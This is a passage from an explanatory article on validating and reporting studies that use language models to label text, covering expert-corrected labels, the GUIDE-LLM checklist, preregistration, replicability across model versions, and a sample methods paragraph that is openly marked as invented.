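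Better human labels can reduce errors of this kind. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) considers projects where ordinary annotators label a sample and an expert decides the final label for only some of those items. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the items the expert had decided, as long as the ordinary labels were informative. But the method treats the expert's labels as correct, so if the expert shares the students' view of the Freedom Party, the corrected estimate will still reflect that view.

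Replacing the model's slant with people's can still help a field as a whole. If ten teams use the same model and each corrects its results with its own reference sample, the corrections remove the slant they share through the model. Their annotators' slants remain, but these partly cancel out in the average of the ten studies, unless all the teams recruited similar people.

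## What a study should report

A corrected estimate reflects the judgment of the people who labelled the reference sample, so readers need to know who they were and how they worked. Much of the published advice disregards validation, including 48 (56.5%) of the 85 papers that favoured annotator models in the review by Baumann and colleagues. The review covers papers that test models or recommend ways to use them, so this figure doesn't show how often researchers validate models in finished studies.

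In 2026 Desai and colleagues counted that directly, in the 50 measurement tasks from their 27 journal papers. For 8 of the tasks, the researchers reported no validation. One team had a model label headlines for four concepts but checked only the most important one, and another compared just 50 of its 68,000 posts with human labels. Reporting on the models themselves was also uneven:

| What the researchers reported | Papers (of 27) | Tasks (of 50) |
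|---|---|---|
| Model | 26 | 48 |
| Prompt | 22 | 45 |
| Settings that control randomness | 11 | 26 |
| What they did with unusable answers | 10 | 21 |
| How they extracted the label from the reply | 4 | 6 |

The first row overstates how many papers identified their model, because for commercial models many gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT", which covers many versions. Publishing the prompt doesn't always show readers what a study meant by a term such as "offensive". In 29 of the tasks, the researchers referred to the concept by a word or short phrase and didn't define it.

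### What readers need to see

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) offers a 14-item list called GUIDE-LLM. Eighty researchers voted on the final items, and each item needed more than two-thirds of the votes. Some of the voters were also authors, so the vote isn't an outside endorsement.

The table lists what a reader of an annotation study needs, and whether the core items of the *GUIDE-LLM* form cover it.

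| Information | Failure it can expose | Core item? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, access date and settings | A later run uses a different model under the same name | Yes |
| Full prompt and codebook | The model and the people applied different definitions | Mostly |
| Every configuration tried, with its result | The team picked the configuration that gave the result it wanted | Partly |
| How the team drew the reference sample, and who labelled it | The sample was too easy, or people had seen the model's labels | Yes |
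| Agreement among people | The codebook was unclear | Yes |
| Error rates by category and group | The model missed a rare category or created a false gap | By group, optional |
| Estimates with and without correction | The finding depends on the model's errors | No |
| Refusals and unparsed outputs | The missing labels are mostly from one kind of post | Yes |
| Ties to the annotator's developer | Someone with an interest in the result influenced it | Yes |

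On the form, researchers describe how they refined their prompts, but comparing models is optional. A reader who sees results from only one configuration can't tell how much the choice mattered. In Kotte's study, Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion varied by 16.8 percentage points across four reasonable prompts.

Agreement among people shows how far to trust a model's score. Cheng and colleagues analyse what happens when the human reference is sometimes wrong. Suppose people and a model each mislabel 10% of posts on a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of posts. If they make the same mistakes, they will agree on every post. Higher agreement can therefore mean that the model shares more of the annotators' errors. Cheng and colleagues find this a much smaller problem once kappa between the model and the reference reaches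 0.5. They also prefer trained annotators to crowd workers for the reference sample, because the trained annotators' agreement with one another was 0.1 to 0.4 points higher.

The form treats funding, free computing and past jobs as competing interests, whether or not the researchers think these affected the work. A study should also state whether the model's developer benefits from the result, as it may when the model grades the developer's own chatbot.

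### Fixing the configuration in advance

Readers have to trust researchers to list every configuration, since nobody else can see the runs they leave out. The usual safeguard against selective reporting is *preregistration*, publishing a time-stamped plan before collecting the data. This works poorly with an existing model, because researchers can run the whole study first and register the plan afterwards. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose running the plan on the next suitable model released.

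Their template for the plan includes the prompt, settings and statistical tests. It also settles some decisions that researchers could otherwise make after seeing the labels:

- which future models are eligible, in enough detail for an outsider to check
- which outputs are valid, and what to do with the rest (for example, rerun them once and then drop them)
- how many invalid outputs will make the team abandon the model and move to the next one
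- what to do if a developer releases an entirely new family of models.

Thomas and colleagues followed their own protocol and registered 11 configurations on 25 March 2026. Grok 4.20 was the first eligible model to appear. Seven configurations had given a false result with the previous model, and six of those no longer did with Grok. This is encouraging, but seven cases are too few to establish a success rate.

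A team can't validate a model that doesn't exist yet, so the plan should also state what error rates on the human reference sample would disqualify the model. Fang and colleagues recommend setting such an accuracy target before annotation starts and basing it on the planned analysis, since estimating a rough trend may require less accuracy than comparing small groups.

A team that can't delay its study until a new model is released could register its configuration before anyone labels the final reference sample, and commit to reporting the corrected estimate. The correction depends on human labels that don't exist yet, so the team would gain little by searching for a favourable configuration before registering.

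### When the model changes or disappears

Even an honest and complete report may not let others repeat the labelling, because many annotator models run on their developers' servers, and the developers can change or withdraw them without notice.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) distinguishes three concepts that researchers often confuse. Replicability means getting the same result from the same data and model, robustness means getting a similar result from the same data with a different model, and reproducibility means getting a similar result from new data with the same model. Some disciplines swap the meanings of replicability and reproducibility, so a study should report whether it kept the data, the model or both the same.

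In a 2024 study, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks with the same models over several months. The labels varied enough to affect later estimates and their statistical significance. They also varied more than crowd workers' labels did, except when the researchers ran an open Llama model on their own computers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of workers, when several pools would have been fairer. Their objection weakens the comparison with people, but not the finding that a single model's labels changed from month to month.

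Such changes don't always happen. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) reran an experiment in which models stood in for human participants. In one condition, GPT-4's average answer was 19.00 in both April and October 2024, with no variation at either time.

Researchers can avoid some of the problem by using a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", through the developer's programming interface. A chat website may add hidden instructions, and *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) warns that a model with memory switched on adapts to its user, which makes its labels harder to replicate. But a precise name doesn't help once the model is unavailable, and some names can later point to a different version. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) acknowledges this risk for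 its own models in its GUIDE-LLM checklist.

Cheng and colleagues use the term *robust reproducibility* for the ability to get the same annotation results after the original model is no longer available. They check an open backup model by testing whether its accuracy differs detectably from the closed model's. A study that does this should report a confidence interval for the difference, because a small sample can easily hide a gap. Suppose that in a sample of 200 posts, 20 are labeled correctly only by the closed model and 10 only by the open model. The closed model's accuracy is then 5 points higher, with a 95% interval from just below 0 to about 10. The test would find no detectable difference, although the open model could be about 10 points worse.

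Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose judging a replication by whether it gives the same distribution of results, since even an unchanged model can produce different output each time. If ten original runs put the share of hateful posts between 29% and 31%, a new run at 30.5% counts as a successful replication, but one at 38% does not. They advise repeating the final analysis as well as the accuracy test, because changing a few labels on influential items can alter a regression even when F1 hardly changes.

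*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that teams running long studies keep a fixed audit set and relabel it before and after any change of model version. The team should also run the old version twice to see how many labels change by chance.

### Where the guidelines differ

The guidelines disagree most about open models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera build their approach around them, and Fang and colleagues focus their guide on open models that researchers can run themselves. Cheng and colleagues accept a closed model if the team has tested an open backup. In GUIDE-LLM, openness appears only in an optional item on why the researchers chose their model. When a closed model labels better, an open backup seems a sensible compromise, since testing it takes only one more run on the reference sample.

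Recommendations also differ on the size of the human-labelled sample. Kotte suggests that even 50 to 100 items, spread across the categories, can reveal serious errors. Cheng and colleagues typically use 100 to 200, and GUIDE-LLM sets no minimum. Samples of this size would have exposed Mistral's 60% false alarm rate, but they are far too small to compare groups. A single minimum can't suit every study, so it would be more useful to require studies to report the number of human-labelled positives in each category and group, with the margins of error.

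Fang and colleagues allow a strong model to draft the reference labels if people then verify them. GUIDE-LLM also permits this, as long as the study reports whether people labelled independently or approved the model's labels afterwards. Labels that people only approved are weaker evidence than labels they assigned without seeing the model's.

Checklists have little effect unless journals require them. Desai and colleagues want journals to adopt explicit rules for model-based measurement, as strict as those for reporting the questions and sampling in a survey.

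### A real report and an invented one

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *BIASTRACE*, studied which habits in a model's written reasoning go with stereotyped answers. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 label about 251,000 passages of reasoning for behaviours such as "overthinking", meaning repeated second-guessing. To validate it, two people independently labelled 100 passages. The paper reports results for all eight labels, including the two that failed. These are five of them:

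| Label | Accuracy | Kappa | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside demographic knowledge | 94% | 0.84 | Kept |
| Overthinking | 83% | 0.64 | Kept |
| Outside topical knowledge | 64% | 0.30 | Kept |
| Missing logic | 49% | 0.18 | Dropped |
| Unresolved | 77% | 0.07 | Dropped |

The researchers dropped every label with a kappa below 0.3. Accuracy alone would have been misleading, since "unresolved", which they dropped, had much higher accuracy than "outside topical knowledge", which they kept.

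The paper also gives enough detail for readers to find its weak points. One label sits exactly on the cut-off, and the target of 0.5 that Cheng and colleagues recommend would have removed two more. The scores cover the full human-labelled set, including the passages that the researchers used to choose the judge and its prompt. They report using 21 passages for that choice and 86 for the final test, which adds up to 107, not 100. They report human agreement only for 12 pilot passages, which the same two people relabelled after refining the instructions. The validation passages came only from two Qwen models, while half of the full dataset came from GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning was much shorter. The error rates may not hold for that half.

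A good methods paragraph can still be fairly short. In this example, the study, the model and all the numbers are invented:

> We measured the share of posts hostile to immigrants on two forums, A and B, with 50,000 posts each. We labelled the posts with ExampleLM 3 (open weights, version of 4 May 2026, temperature 0), which we ran on our own computers in June 2026. The codebook, prompts, code and raw outputs are in the online appendix. We tried six configurations on 300 posts and chose the one with the highest kappa. We preregistered that choice and our analysis before anyone labelled the test sample. Three trained students then labelled 1,000 random posts per forum without seeing the model's labels (alpha = 0.71), and we used their majority label as the reference. The model missed 15% of the 100 hostile posts from A and 20% of the 150 from B, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the others.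 The students also labelled the 212 posts in the full collection (140 of them from B) for which the model gave no valid label. Hostile posts were 5.3 percentage points more common on B before correction (16.8% against 11.5%) and 4.4 points more common after it (95% interval 2.2 to 6.6). The human labels alone gave a difference of 5.0 points (2.1 to 7.9). The other five configurations gave uncorrected differences of 3.9 to 7.4 points. None of us has received money or computing from the model's developer, which has no stake in either forum.

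A reader can work out from these figures that the model overstated hostility by 1.2 points on A and by 2.1 on B, and that the correction removed the 0.9-point difference.
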